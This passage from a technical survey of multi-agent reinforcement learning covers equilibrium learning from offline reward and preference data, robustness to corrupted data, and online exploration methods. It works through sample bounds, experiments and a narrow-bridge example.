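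| The transition error levels off above zero as M grows | The transition class is too simple, or agents affect each other's states | A richer model, with other agents' states and actions as inputs if that helps |
| The gain in the learned game is positive and falls as T grows | Training stopped too early | More iterations |
| The gain in the learned game levels off above zero as T grows | The penalty holds the policies back | A smaller λ, if the data cover the policies that result |

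A second way to reduce distribution shift under the trained policies is to raise λ, which keeps those policies closer to the data. This does not improve the data on agent i's own deviation, so if the large error appears only there, the designer needs different data.

At the narrow bridge, for example, more iterations cannot help because the cars already play an equilibrium of the learned game. The problem is the reward error under the trained policies, and recordings in which both cars go would correct it directly.

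Terms can also cancel, so the designer should recompute the whole gap after each change. At the bridge, lowering λ below 0.1 reduced the remaining regret in the learned game but raised the true gap. As a cross-check, the designer can retrain with the true reward in place of the learned one, and then with the true dynamics in place of the learned ones. If the gap nearly disappears in one of these runs, the model replaced in that run is the one to improve.

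A simulator result carries over to the real system only if the simulator reproduces the log's coverage and the way agents interact. For one-step games, a designer can also use the real log to compute Wang and colleagues' certificate, an upper bound on the true gap. Their error estimates include the random noise in the rewards, so the certificate can't fall below a minimum set by that noise. If an agent's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 around their mean at every joint action, each of the two square roots in the certificate is at least 0.2, so the certificate is at least 0.4 even if the learned reward is perfect.

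No such check can assess actions that are missing from the log. Wang and colleagues constructed two games that produce identical logs, although the unrecorded action earns 0.50 on average in one and 0.55 in the other. No test based on the log can tell which game produced it better than a coin toss, so the designer has to try the action to find out.

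## Using preference data and aiming for a Nash equilibrium

The analysis so far assumes that the log records each agent's reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a numerical reward, but people can watch two recordings and choose the better one. Learning from these choices changes how the designer measures reward error. The theory for preference data also replaces no-regret training with a search that can reach a Nash equilibrium.

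### Learning a reward from comparisons

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study datasets of paired trajectories, where a trajectory is the full record of states and joint actions in one episode. For each pair (τ, τ′), every agent has a label showing which trajectory it prefers. Let Rᵢ(τ) be agent i's total reward over τ. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of noisy choice, assumes

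P(i prefers τ to τ′) = exp(Rᵢ(τ)) / [ exp(Rᵢ(τ)) + exp(Rᵢ(τ′)) ].

This probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. It is 50% for equal totals, 62% for a difference of 0.5, 73% for 1 and 99.3% for 5. At the narrow bridge, a car would prefer going alone (a reward of 1) to waiting while the other car goes (0.5) in 62% of comparisons.

Maximum likelihood picks the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable. If rewards are linear in known features, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two trajectories' features.

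Adding the same number to the reward at every step raises the total rewards of both trajectories equally and leaves every choice probability unchanged, so that number cannot be learned from any amount of preference data. This does no harm, because a constant error cancels in the five-term regret decomposition.

Comparisons also provide little information about when an agent earned its reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes. Rewarding each cooked dish and rewarding each served dish produce very similar totals, since a complete cycle includes both. The totals differ much only under a policy that cooks without serving. If the log contains no such behavior, we cannot tell from the comparisons which reward is right.

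The scale of the learned reward depends on the noise level assumed in the model. If people choose more consistently than that noise level implies, the fitted rewards are too large, and so are the gaps calculated from them. The Nash equilibria stay the same, because multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive number doesn't change which actions it prefers.

### Reward and transition uncertainty

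Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume a linear Markov game, in which d known features ψ(s, a) of the joint state and action determine both rewards and transition probabilities. Let ψ(τ) be the features of all H steps placed end to end. Two matrices describe what the data contain:

Σ_R = I + Σ (ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′))(ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′))ᵀ

Σ_P,ₕ = I + Σ [ ψ(sₕ, aₕ)ψ(sₕ, aₕ)ᵀ + ψ(s′ₕ, a′ₕ)ψ(s′ₕ, a′ₕ)ᵀ ]

I is the identity matrix, and both sums run over all recorded pairs. The reward matrix Σ_R uses differences between the two trajectories in a pair because the labels depend only on them. The transition matrix Σ_P,ₕ uses each trajectory separately because every recorded move provides information about the dynamics. A pair of identical trajectories therefore adds to the transition matrix but not to the reward matrix.

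The uncertainty of a policy π is

U(π) = E_π[ Σₕ √( ψ̄ₕᵀ Σ_R⁻¹ ψ̄ₕ ) + Σₕ √( ψₕᵀ Σ_P,ₕ⁻¹ ψₕ ) ],

where ψₕ is the feature vector at step h, and ψ̄ₕ is the same vector in the h-th block of a longer vector that is otherwise zero. With suitable multipliers on the two sums, of order √(dH) for rewards and dH for transitions, this quantity bounds the whole error in π's estimated value. The four model-error terms of the split therefore reduce to two numbers, one for the deviation and one for the policy it departs from.

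However, the reward half of U(π) has a flaw. Suppose a single car has the feature vector (1, 0) for going and (0, 1) for waiting, and the data contain 10,000 comparisons of the two. The reward uncertainty of going is then 0.71, and more comparisons will not reduce it, because it comes from the constant that comparisons cannot determine. The uncertainty of the difference between going and waiting, calculated from the same matrix with the vector (1, −1), is only 0.01.

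Every linear Markov game has this problem. The next-state probabilities sum to 1 for every state and action, so some fixed weighting of the features always equals 1, and every comparison cancels in that direction. With one feature for each joint state and action, the published bound on the gap stays at least of order H, the largest possible return, however much data the designer collects. A bound that works has to measure the uncertainty in differences from a reference policy, where the constant has already cancelled.

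### Choosing the policy with the smallest estimated gap

DR-AC trains agents in one learned game and bounds the damage afterwards. The alternative is to estimate the gap of every candidate policy, allowing for uncertainty, and return the policy with the smallest estimate. For each agent, the designer computes an optimistic value Vᵢ⁺(π₋ᵢ), which is with high probability at least the true value of the best deviation. The designer also computes a pessimistic value Vᵢ⁻(π), which is at most the true value of π. The estimated gap is

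G(π) = Σᵢ [ Vᵢ⁺(π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ⁻(π) ].

It bounds the total gap from above, meaning the sum of all the agents' gaps. Let π̃ be the product policy with the smallest G, and let π⋆ be any Nash equilibrium. Then

total gap of π̃ ≤ G(π̃) ≤ G(π⋆).

Since no agent can gain by deviating from π⋆, its best-deviation value equals Vᵢ(π⋆), and

G(π⋆) = Σᵢ [ Vᵢ⁺(π⋆₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π⋆) ] + Σᵢ [ Vᵢ(π⋆) − Vᵢ⁻(π⋆) ].

The first sum is the optimistic error for deviations from the equilibrium, and the second is the pessimistic error for the equilibrium. Unilateral coverage keeps both small. The data need not cover π̃ well, because a poorly covered policy has a large estimated gap and is selected only if the equilibrium's estimated gap is at least as large.

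Suppose the bridge data determine every reward exactly except the reward when both cars go, which could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

| Policy | Optimistic deviation values | Pessimistic values | Estimated gap | True total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0.8 + 0.8 | 0 + 0 | 1.6 | 1 |
| One goes, the other waits | 1 + 0.8 | 1 + 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both wait | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 2 | 2 |

The search chooses the policy in which one car goes and the other waits, which is a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Randomized policies do no better here. The designer can calculate the 0.3 from the data, so it serves as a guarantee about the true game. The split can't provide such a guarantee because its error terms are unknown. The search improves on the earlier outcome, in which both cars always went, because it uses the interval. With 0.8 as a point estimate, the policy in which both cars go would have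 an estimated gap of 0.

This method has no online-learning term if the search finds the exact minimum, but that search is usually infeasible. Evaluating one joint policy is manageable, since finding the best deviation is a single-agent planning problem, but there are too many joint policies to evaluate them all. A single car with 100 local states and five actions has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, deterministic policies for just one step.

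### Where the method comes from

The estimated gap comes from *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022). Earlier offline methods relied on pessimism, and to the authors' knowledge, this was the first offline algorithm to also use optimism. Both are necessary in games because underestimating the value of a deviation would make a bad policy look stable.

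Cui and Du's other main idea is to narrow the intervals by computing one directly for the policy's average value. The usual approach computes an interval for each joint action and then averages the intervals under the policy. If 10,000 samples are spread evenly over 100 joint actions, each joint action has 100 samples and an error of about 0.1. Averaging the 100 interval widths still gives about 0.1, but the error of the overall average is only about 0.01 because the individual errors largely cancel.

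The distinction matters little for a single agent, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a Nash equilibrium may require randomizing over many joint actions. With Cui and Du's intervals, the data requirement grows with the sum of the agents' action counts instead of their product. For ten cars with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is nearly ten million. The requirement also depends on the unilateral coverage coefficient. If the designer can restrict the search to a smaller class of policies, the logarithm of that class's size replaces this sum.

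An earlier lower bound shows that learning a Nash equilibrium in a game with many players can require exponentially many samples. Cui and Du explain that this bound does not contradict their result, because a dataset that covers an equilibrium and its deviations already contains information about where the equilibrium is. For two-player zero-sum games, they also avoid the exhaustive search by working backwards from the last step and solving a convex optimization problem at each state.

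Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, extended the method beyond games that are tabular or linear in known features. For each policy, they keep all the candidate Q-functions that are nearly consistent with the data, instead of adding a bonus at every state. A candidate is nearly consistent if its value at each recorded step is close to the reward plus its value at the next step. The highest and lowest initial values among these candidates give the optimistic and pessimistic estimates. The class of candidates must contain a good approximation to the Q-function of every relevant policy. Computing a step's value from any candidate's value at the next step must also give a function close to one in the class.

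The same framework covers Nash equilibria, CCEs and correlated equilibria, which differ in the deviations and joint policies they allow. In a correlated equilibrium, an agent sees its recommended action before deciding whether to switch actions.

Zhang, Bai and Jiang also relax unilateral coverage. Their bound can leave a poorly covered deviation out of the worst-case estimation error and instead count how much better that deviation might be than a well-covered one. Zhan and colleagues' off-support loss reflects the same trade-off. Zhang, Bai and Jiang's condition coincides with unilateral coverage in the worst case but is much weaker in some games.

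In tabular games, a Q-function that takes all the agents' actions as inputs brings back an exponential dependence on the number of agents. A variant of the algorithm avoids this by estimating state values and reweighting the samples to correct for the difference between recorded and evaluated actions.

### Experiments with preference data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove their guarantee for a version of Cui and Du's search but, because that search is computationally inefficient, test a simpler procedure:

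1. Fit a neural reward model to the preferences, with a penalty on sudden changes between consecutive steps.
2. Fit an imitation model that estimates how likely each action is in the dataset.
3. Train a value decomposition network on the learned reward plus β times the logarithm of the imitation model's probability.

The experiments used Overcooked and three particle environments, in which simple agents move in a plane. In Spread, the agents try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents has a target that only the other one knows, so they have to communicate. In Tag, three predators chase a prey whose policy is fixed. The preference labels came from a Bradley-Terry model applied to the true returns, not from human raters.

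Each dataset mixed trajectories from up to four sources: experts, teams of experts with one weaker agent ("unilateral"), teams of half-trained agents, and agents acting at random. The total was 38,400 trajectories for each particle environment and 960 for Overcooked. The table gives average test returns, where higher is better.

| Dataset (expert : unilateral : half-trained : random) | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
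|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified (1 : 1 : 1 : 1) | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 |
| Mix-Unilateral (2 : 1 : 0 : 1) | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| Mix-Expert (3 : 0 : 0 : 1) | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| Pure-Expert (4 : 0 : 0 : 0) | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 |

The choice among the four datasets made almost no difference in Spread. In Reference, expert data alone did badly, but adding random trajectories was enough to fix this, and unilateral data didn't help further. This is probably because experts behave alike, so comparing them reveals little about what makes play good. The researchers found that the reward model trained on these comparisons gave uninformative predictions. They report that in Tag, which requires precise movements, the share of expert data mattered more than diversity.

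Only the Overcooked results clearly support the theory about deviations. Replacing some of the expert data with unilateral data raised the return from 35 to 222, and from 50 to 215 with a second algorithm, MABCQ. But a weaker teammate provides only some of the possible deviations. The experiments also measured team returns in cooperative tasks, not how much an agent could gain by deviating, so they do not test the bound on the gap.

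### Reward smoothing and the pessimism penalty

Since the labels depend only on total rewards, a reward model can fit them equally well by putting an episode's whole reward on the last step, which gives the agents little guidance before then. The smoothing penalty addresses this problem. Removing it lowered the return from −20.82 to −22.21 in Spread and from −18.89 to −21.86 in Reference, but did no harm in Tag (30.77 without the penalty, 28.88 with it) or Overcooked (240 without, 239 with).

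Smoothing helped even though it made the model fit the preferences slightly worse. At the weight used in the particle environments, it raised the loss on the preference data from 0.350 to 0.361 in Spread and from 0.358 to 0.393 in Reference. Among rewards that explain the labels about equally well, some are easier to train on.

Error in the step-by-step rewards also predicted performance poorly. In Overcooked, the reward learned from the diversified dataset had a mean squared error of 2.04 relative to the true reward, after both were standardized. Two unrelated standardized signals would have an error of 2. Yet agents trained on this reward earned 239, while those trained on the reward learned from expert data alone earned 3, despite its lower error of 1.72.

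The pessimism penalty had a larger effect in Tag and Overcooked. These are the returns on the diversified dataset:

| Environment | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −22.56 | −22.03 | −20.82 | −20.46 | −20.35 |
| Tag | 4.11 | 4.25 | 10.96 | 28.88 | 29.53 |
| Reference | −19.69 | −19.37 | −18.89 | −18.33 | −18.54 |
| Overcooked | 0 | 0 | 149.53 | 238.89 | 240 |

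Very large values of β do little harm because the researchers cap the penalty at 10 per step. A higher β applies the full penalty to more actions but does not raise the cap. At β = 1, only actions with an estimated probability below about 0.005% receive the full penalty. This threshold rises to 37% at β = 10 and 90% at β = 100.

The procedure did not scale well with the number of agents. In Spread with four agents, training on the Mix-Unilateral dataset gave a return of −31.1 per agent, compared with −50.8 for random play. With six agents, the returns were −26.9 and −28.6. With seven, the trained agents did worse than random play, at −25.5 compared with −23.6.

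### When some of the data are corrupted

Nika and colleagues study corrupted preference data, where an attacker sees the whole dataset before altering a fraction ε of it and may change trajectories as well as labels. Their methods also estimate optimistic and pessimistic values and minimize the estimated gap, but use estimators that tolerate outliers. For rewards, they use trimmed maximum likelihood, which sets aside the samples that fit worst.

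Their bounds on the total gap have the following parts, up to logarithmic factors, where B = 1/√C_R + 1/√C_P + 1/√T₁ and poly(d) is an unspecified polynomial in the number of features.

| Target and coverage | Corruption | Limited data | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, uniform | (1/ξ_R + 1/ξ_P)·HN·ε^(1−o(1)) | H²N·√poly(d) / (ξ_P·√M) | None |
| Nash, unilateral | B·H^(5/2)·N·d^(3/4)·√ε | B·H²N·√poly(d) / √M | None |
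| CCE, unilateral | B·H^(5/2)·N·d^(3/4)·√ε | B·H²N·√poly(d) / √M | HN²/T₂ |

The coefficients ξ_R and C_R measure how well the data cover rewards, and ξ_P and C_P measure how well they cover transitions. Larger values mean better coverage. The part due to corruption does not contain M, so collecting more data with the same fraction of altered samples will not reduce it. The part due to limited data is the usual sampling error.

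The exponent of ε in the bound depends on the data's coverage. With uniform coverage, robust regression recovers the model's parameters in every direction to within an error roughly proportional to ε. With the weaker unilateral coverage, it controls only the average squared prediction error, which is proportional to ε, so the bound has a term in √ε. Reducing the corrupted fraction ε from 1% to 0.25% then only halves that term. Nika and colleagues leave open whether √ε is the best possible rate under unilateral coverage.

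The bounds are very loose. With ten agents, five steps, 20 features and C_R = C_P = 1, the corruption part for unilateral coverage falls below the largest possible total gap of 50 only if fewer than about two samples in 100,000 are corrupted (setting constants to 1 and ignoring T₁). For uniform coverage, the full theorem multiplies the reward part by exp(H + √log(N/(2δε))), a factor that the summary bound in the table omits. This factor is about 3,100 for the same game with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Such a factor is natural for preference data because labels carry little information about the size of large differences. People prefer the better trajectory 99.3% of the time when the totals differ by 5 and 99.8% of the time when they differ by 6.

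A more basic problem is that the uniform coverage condition, as stated, can never hold. It requires the recorded feature differences to vary in every direction, but in a linear Markov game they never vary in the direction that represents a constant reward. The natural fix is to require coverage only in the other directions, since a constant reward does not affect the gap. The unilateral condition doesn't have this problem, because it compares differences in the data with differences between a deviation and a behavior policy.

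With unilateral coverage, many reward functions may fit the corrupted preferences almost equally well. Nika and colleagues use T₁ steps of gradient ascent to look for the one that maximizes the equilibrium's gap. They cannot calculate the true gradient, so they substitute the average feature difference between the two behavior policies that generated the data. More steps can at most halve the bound, because C_P is at most 1, so 1/√T₁ never exceeds 1/√C_P.

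### Moving from Nash to CCE

Both Nash methods have to search over joint policies, so Nika and colleagues aim for a CCE instead to make the computation feasible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each state, it uses the optimistic and pessimistic values to define a one-step game and runs a no-regret rule called Optimistic Hedge for T₂ iterations. It then averages the joint policies and uses the average to compute the values for the step before. As in Yorulmaz and Basar's method, carrying out the averaged policy requires a new shared random draw at every step.

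This reintroduces an online-learning term, HN²/T₂. With ten agents and five steps, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 5,000 iterations at each state and step, ignoring constants and logarithms. Optimistic Hedge, like the other fast rules, relies on exact payoffs, which the estimated game supplies.

The computation is feasible only in a limited sense, because the running time contains the term (Nd)^log(1/ε), which is about 4 × 10¹⁰ for ten agents, 20 features and ε = 0.01. Nika and colleagues have not yet tested any of the three algorithms in experiments.

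### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Sometimes the designer has neither rewards nor preferences, only recordings of experts. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which rewards could explain experts who play a Nash equilibrium. Their example is the stag hunt, where two players each choose stag or hare. If both choose stag, the observation implies only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The rewards when both choose hare could be anything. Both choosing hare is a second equilibrium in the original game, but under some rewards that fit the observation, it is not an equilibrium and stag is the better choice whatever the other player does. If the experts randomize in a known way, the designer can learn more from their action probabilities, but in general only each action's reward averaged over the other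 players' actions.

Freihaut and Ramponi also split the gap into reward and transition errors under two policies, the recovered policy and a deviation from it. They have no learning term because they assume the recovered policy is an exact Nash equilibrium of the recovered game. Their printed inequality defines the reward error as true minus learned under both policies, but under the recovered policy it should be learned minus true. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 and a learned reward of 0.3 for both actions, the printed bound is 0.4 but the true gap is 0.6. Using the absolute value of each error corrects the bound.

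## Changing the split when agents can collect new data

If the agents can play the true game during training, the designer does not need a dataset that already covers every deviation, because the algorithm can try a deviation and record the result. However, the agents may play badly while they learn, so online analyses usually bound the cumulative gap, which is the sum of the gaps of the policies from every round.

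The cumulative gap is stricter than regret because it allows a different deviation in each round. If the gap is at most εT for every agent, the uniform mixture of the T policies is an ε-approximate CCE, even against an agent that infers during an episode which round's policy the others are following. The possibility of such inference was the reason for assuming decoupled transitions.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, bound the cumulative gap for an algorithm they call VMG (Value-incentivized Markov Game solver).

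### One round of VMG

The simplest version covers one-step, two-player zero-sum games. Let r⋆(p, q) be the row player's average true reward when the row player follows p and the column player follows q. Each play of the game reveals one noisy reward. Round t has four steps:

1. Compute a Nash equilibrium (pₜ, qₜ) of the current learned game r̂ₜ₋₁.
2. Fit a new reward r̂ₜ to all the data so far, with a preference for rewards that would make the players want to leave (pₜ, qₜ).
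3. In the new learned game, compute the row player's best response p′ₜ to qₜ and the column player's best response q′ₜ to pₜ.
4. Play (p′ₜ, qₜ) once and (pₜ, q′ₜ) once in the true game, and add both results to the data.

The fit in step 2 minimizes

Lₜ(r) − α·Gₜ(r), where Gₜ(r) = max over p of r(p, qₜ) − min over q of r(pₜ, q).

Lₜ(r) is the total squared error on the data. Gₜ(r) is the total gap that (pₜ, qₜ) would have if r were the true reward. The weight α sets how strongly the fit favors a large gap.

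In Cui and Du's pair of games, for example, the data determine three of the four rewards but never include (a₂, b₁), whose reward is 0 in game 1 and 1 in game 2. Suppose the current learned game is game 1, with equilibrium (a₁, b₁). Every value between 0 and 1 for the missing reward fits the data equally well, but 1 gives the largest gap, so the new fit uses 1. The row player's best response is then a₂, so the players try (a₂, b₁), which no offline algorithm could assess.

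### The incentive in place of a bonus

Most online algorithms explore by adding a bonus to each estimated reward, with larger bonuses where there is less data. Calculating the bonus requires a confidence interval, which is hard to construct for a neural network. VMG replaces the bonus with the extra term in the fit, so it doesn't need a confidence interval.

Suppose the players have tried (a₂, b₁) n times and always received 0, and the current equilibrium is again (a₁, b₁). Raising the fitted reward for (a₂, b₁) to some x above 0.25 adds n·x² to the squared error but reduces the objective by α·(x − 0.25). The best such x is α/(2n), capped at 1, and it gives a lower objective than an estimate of 0 only while n is below α. The incentive therefore acts like a bonus of α/(2n) that disappears after α tries, so with α = 100 it disappears after 100.

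Yang and colleagues trace the idea to a 1982 paper by Kumar and Becker on controlling a single system. Xiong and colleagues had already applied it to general-sum games in 2023. Their algorithm computes an incentivized payoff for every joint policy in a class and then solves a game whose actions are those policies, whereas VMG needs one fit per round.

### The online split

The total gap in round t is exactly the sum of four terms. The table gives their values for the round in which the players first try (a₂, b₁).

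| Term | Definition | True game is game 1 | True game is game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the true game against the learned one | Gₜ(r⋆) − Gₜ(r̂ₜ) | −0.75 | 0 |
| Prediction error of the new model | [r̂ₜ − r⋆](p′ₜ, qₜ) + [r⋆ − r̂ₜ](pₜ, q′ₜ) | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction error of the old model | [r⋆ − r̂ₜ₋₁](p′ₜ, qₜ) + [r̂ₜ₋₁ − r⋆](pₜ, q′ₜ) | 0 | 1 |
| Equilibrium term | r̂ₜ₋₁(p′ₜ, qₜ) − r̂ₜ₋₁(pₜ, q′ₜ) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
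| Total gap | Gₜ(r⋆) | 0 | 0.75 |

In both games, one of the two models has an error of 1 on a pair that the players are about to try. The offline split does not guarantee this, since its reward errors can be on actions that nobody will ever record.

**Value of the true game against the learned one.** Since r̂ₜ minimizes the objective, it does at least as well as r⋆, which gives

Gₜ(r⋆) − Gₜ(r̂ₜ) ≤ [ Lₜ(r⋆) − Lₜ(r̂ₜ) ] / α.

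A wrong model can fit noisy data better than the true reward does, but only slightly. Let Eₜ be the sum, over all earlier rounds, of the new model's mean squared error under the policies played in that round. With high probability, Lₜ(r⋆) − Lₜ(r̂ₜ) is at most −Eₜ/2 plus a noise term of order d·log T, where d is the number of features in a linear reward model. This bound is lower when the model fits past play badly.

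**Prediction errors.** A linear model that was accurate on all earlier policies can be badly wrong about a new one only if the new policy's features point in a direction that the data barely cover. Playing that policy then adds data in that direction, so with d features, large errors soon stop occurring. Yang and colleagues show that, when α is of order √T, the two prediction errors summed over all rounds are at most Σₜ Eₜ/(2α) plus a term of order α·d·log T.

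The **equilibrium term** is never positive because, in the old learned game, p′ₜ cannot earn more against qₜ than pₜ does, and q′ₜ cannot hold pₜ to less than qₜ does. If a solver finds only an approximate equilibrium of that game, with a total gap of ε, the term can be as large as ε, for a total of up to εT over training.

When we add the bounds, the Σₜ Eₜ/(2α) terms cancel, much as the leftover penalty cancelled part of the reward error in DR-AC's one-step analysis. The remaining terms are of order d·log T·(T/α + α). Choosing α of order √T makes the cumulative gap of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

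### The bounds and their assumptions

For one-step zero-sum games, the d√T bound requires expected rewards that are linear in d known features, a model class that contains the true reward, and noise without heavy tails, but it doesn't require coverage. Reaching a total gap of ε takes on the order of d²/ε² samples. The dependence on d and T is close to the best possible, because even a single agent with linear rewards faces a lower bound of order d√T. If the rewards have no known structure, each action pair needs its own feature, so d can be large.

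The Markov version covers any number of agents and allows them to affect each other's states. It assumes the true transition model is a weighted mixture of d known transition models. In each round, the agents first play their current equilibrium for one episode. They then play one more episode for each agent, in which that agent switches to its best response. The cumulative gap, averaged over agents, is of order d√(H³T), so reaching an average gap of ε takes about N·d²·H³/ε² episodes.

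With ten agents, five steps and d = 20, reaching an average gap of 1 takes about 500,000 episodes (setting constants and logarithms to 1). If returns were not capped at 5, one agent could then have a gap of 10 while the others had gaps of zero. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 for every agent under product policies requires an average of 0.1, which takes 50 million episodes. In general-sum games, the algorithm's usual target is a CCE.

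This theorem assumes the rewards are known. Yang and colleagues say that learning them too would be straightforward, but they do not prove a bound for that case. *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers two-player games in which both rewards and transitions are unknown but linear in known features. Without a penalty, its bound on the cumulative gap is of order d^(3/2)·H²·√T.

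### What a KL penalty improves

Nayak and colleagues' main result concerns games in which each player's objective includes a penalty of λ times the KL divergence of its policy from a fixed reference policy. The penalty reduces the effect of prediction errors. Without it, overestimating an action by e can cause a player a loss of up to e. With it, the best policy changes smoothly with the estimated rewards, so a small error moves the policy only slightly from the optimum and causes a loss proportional to e²/λ.

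For example, suppose two actions are equally good, the reference policy is uniform and λ = 1. A player who overestimates one action by 0.1 chooses it 52.5% of the time and loses about 0.00125. Halving the error cuts the loss to about 0.0003. Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√t, so their sum over a million rounds is about 2,000, while the sum of their squares is about 14.

This changes the cumulative gap in one-step games from order d√T to order d²·(log T)²/λ. The proof fixes the opponent's policy in each round and adapts a single-agent argument from *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Unlike VMG, the algorithm uses explicit bonuses. For Markov games the bound is d³·H⁷·(log T)²/λ. The power of H is high partly because each player's value includes the opponent's penalty, so a player can gain by steering the game to states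 where the opponent's policy is far from its reference.

Like Chen and Zhang's offline rate, this rate applies only to the penalized gap, which can be smaller than a player's true gap by up to λ·log A with a uniform reference and A actions. Keeping that difference below ε requires λ of about ε/log A. This raises the sample requirement from d²/(λε) to d²·log A/ε², which is no better than VMG's d²/ε².

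### Online preference learning

In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) show that a strong enough penalty can also replace the exploration bonus. They study a zero-sum game in which two players each propose a response, and a player's reward is the probability that people prefer its response. These preferences can be cyclic, which no Bradley-Terry reward can represent. In each round, the algorithm fits the preferences by maximum likelihood and solves the penalized game. It then collects one comparison between a response from the equilibrium policy and one from the reference policy.

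The penalty keeps every response's probability within a factor of e^(1/λ) of its reference probability. The probabilities that two rounds' policies assign to a response therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2/λ), so data from earlier rounds always cover the current policy. This factor is a concentrability coefficient that the penalty guarantees, so it doesn't have to be assumed. It is 7.4 at λ = 1 but about 485 million at λ = 0.1.

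The resulting bound on the cumulative penalized gap is of order e^(3/λ)·(log T)²/λ for a fixed number of candidate preference functions. Wang and colleagues also tighten an earlier bound that depends on the eluder dimension, a measure of how long a model that fits the old inputs can keep mispredicting new ones. At λ = 1, the factor multiplying that dimension falls from about 8,100 to 2.7. Both improvements concern the prediction errors.

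For weak penalties, explicit bonuses give a better bound. Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off only for a single agent with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, sampling without a bonus had lower regret than the bonus method under strong and moderate penalties, but higher regret under weak ones.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) obtains regret of order (log T)²/λ without a bonus, but assumes that the available features are diverse enough to provide exploration. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) instead addresses the equilibrium term. It proves that, without any penalty, a learning rule for preference games eventually approaches the equilibrium exponentially fast. This reduces the computation needed to solve each learned game, but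 not the number of comparisons needed to learn it.

*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves an offline rate of 1/M for zero-sum games under unilateral coverage, matching Chen and Zhang's offline rate for penalized games. The table compares the rates, omitting constants and logarithms. M is the number of recorded samples, and T is the number of rounds of play.

| Result | Main requirement | Bound on the gap |
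|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, Markov games, K = 2 | State coverage, decoupled transitions | M^(−1/8), plus the off-support loss |
| Cui and Du, zero-sum Markov games | Unilateral coverage | 1/√M |
| *Beyond Pessimism*, zero-sum games | Unilateral coverage | 1/M, penalized gap |
| Yang and colleagues, one-step zero-sum games | Trial play | d/√T |
| Yang and colleagues, general-sum Markov games | Trial play, known rewards | d·√(H³/T), averaged over agents |
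| Nayak and colleagues, zero-sum Markov games | Trial play | d³H⁷/(λT), penalized gap |
| Wang and colleagues, preference games | Trial play | e^(3/λ)/(λT), penalized gap |

### What trial play costs

VMG tests whatever could still be profitable, which can be dangerous. Suppose we use the same incentive to learn the rewards at the narrow bridge, where a car earns 0.5 by waiting while the other goes and 0 if both go. Before both cars have tried going, the reward for doing so could be anything up to 1. The fit therefore sets this reward to 1 for the waiting car, and the algorithm sends that car onto the bridge. After n collisions, a fitted reward of 1 adds n to the squared error but still reduces the objective by 0.5α. With α = 100, the cars collide about 50 times before the fit stops setting this reward to 1. Since α grows as √T, a longer training run causes more collisions.

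The regret bound counts each collision as a loss of at most 1 and limits only the total. It also doesn't fully cover what happens during training, because in the one-step version the cumulative gap measures the equilibrium pair (pₜ, qₜ), while the players play best responses to it. In rock-paper-scissors, a best response to the equilibrium may be to play rock every time. That is harmless when the designer controls both players, but an outside opponent could exploit it.

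Prior knowledge can prevent some of this. If the designer excludes every reward function that gives more than 0.5 when both cars go, the incentive never favors a collision. Adding existing collision records to the data before training would have a similar effect. With a KL penalty, the designer can also give a dangerous action zero probability in the reference policy, so no agent ever takes it. But if that action was the best one, the agents forgo its value, as with the off-support loss.

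Another option is to explore only during a planned period, perhaps under supervision. The paper on bilinear preferences analyzes an explore-then-commit method of this kind. For a fixed penalty, the method's regret grows as √T instead of (log T)².

The algorithm in *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) loses only a constant amount in total compared with a strategy the designer already trusts, however long play continues, and on the order of √T compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. But the trusted strategy must itself explore enough, so a car's strategy of always waiting would not qualify. A constant bound on total expected loss also allows a single serious accident.

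When experts are available, the agents can ask them what to do instead of learning from bad outcomes. Viano and colleagues let the learner query an expert equilibrium policy at any state it reaches. The number of samples needed then depends on the number of features rather than on the concentrability coefficient that imitation from fixed data requires. The learner must still reach the states it asks about, and the method begins with a warm-up phase that explores without rewards. In Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4, where exploring takes only computing time, a neural-network version clearly outperformed behavior cloning.
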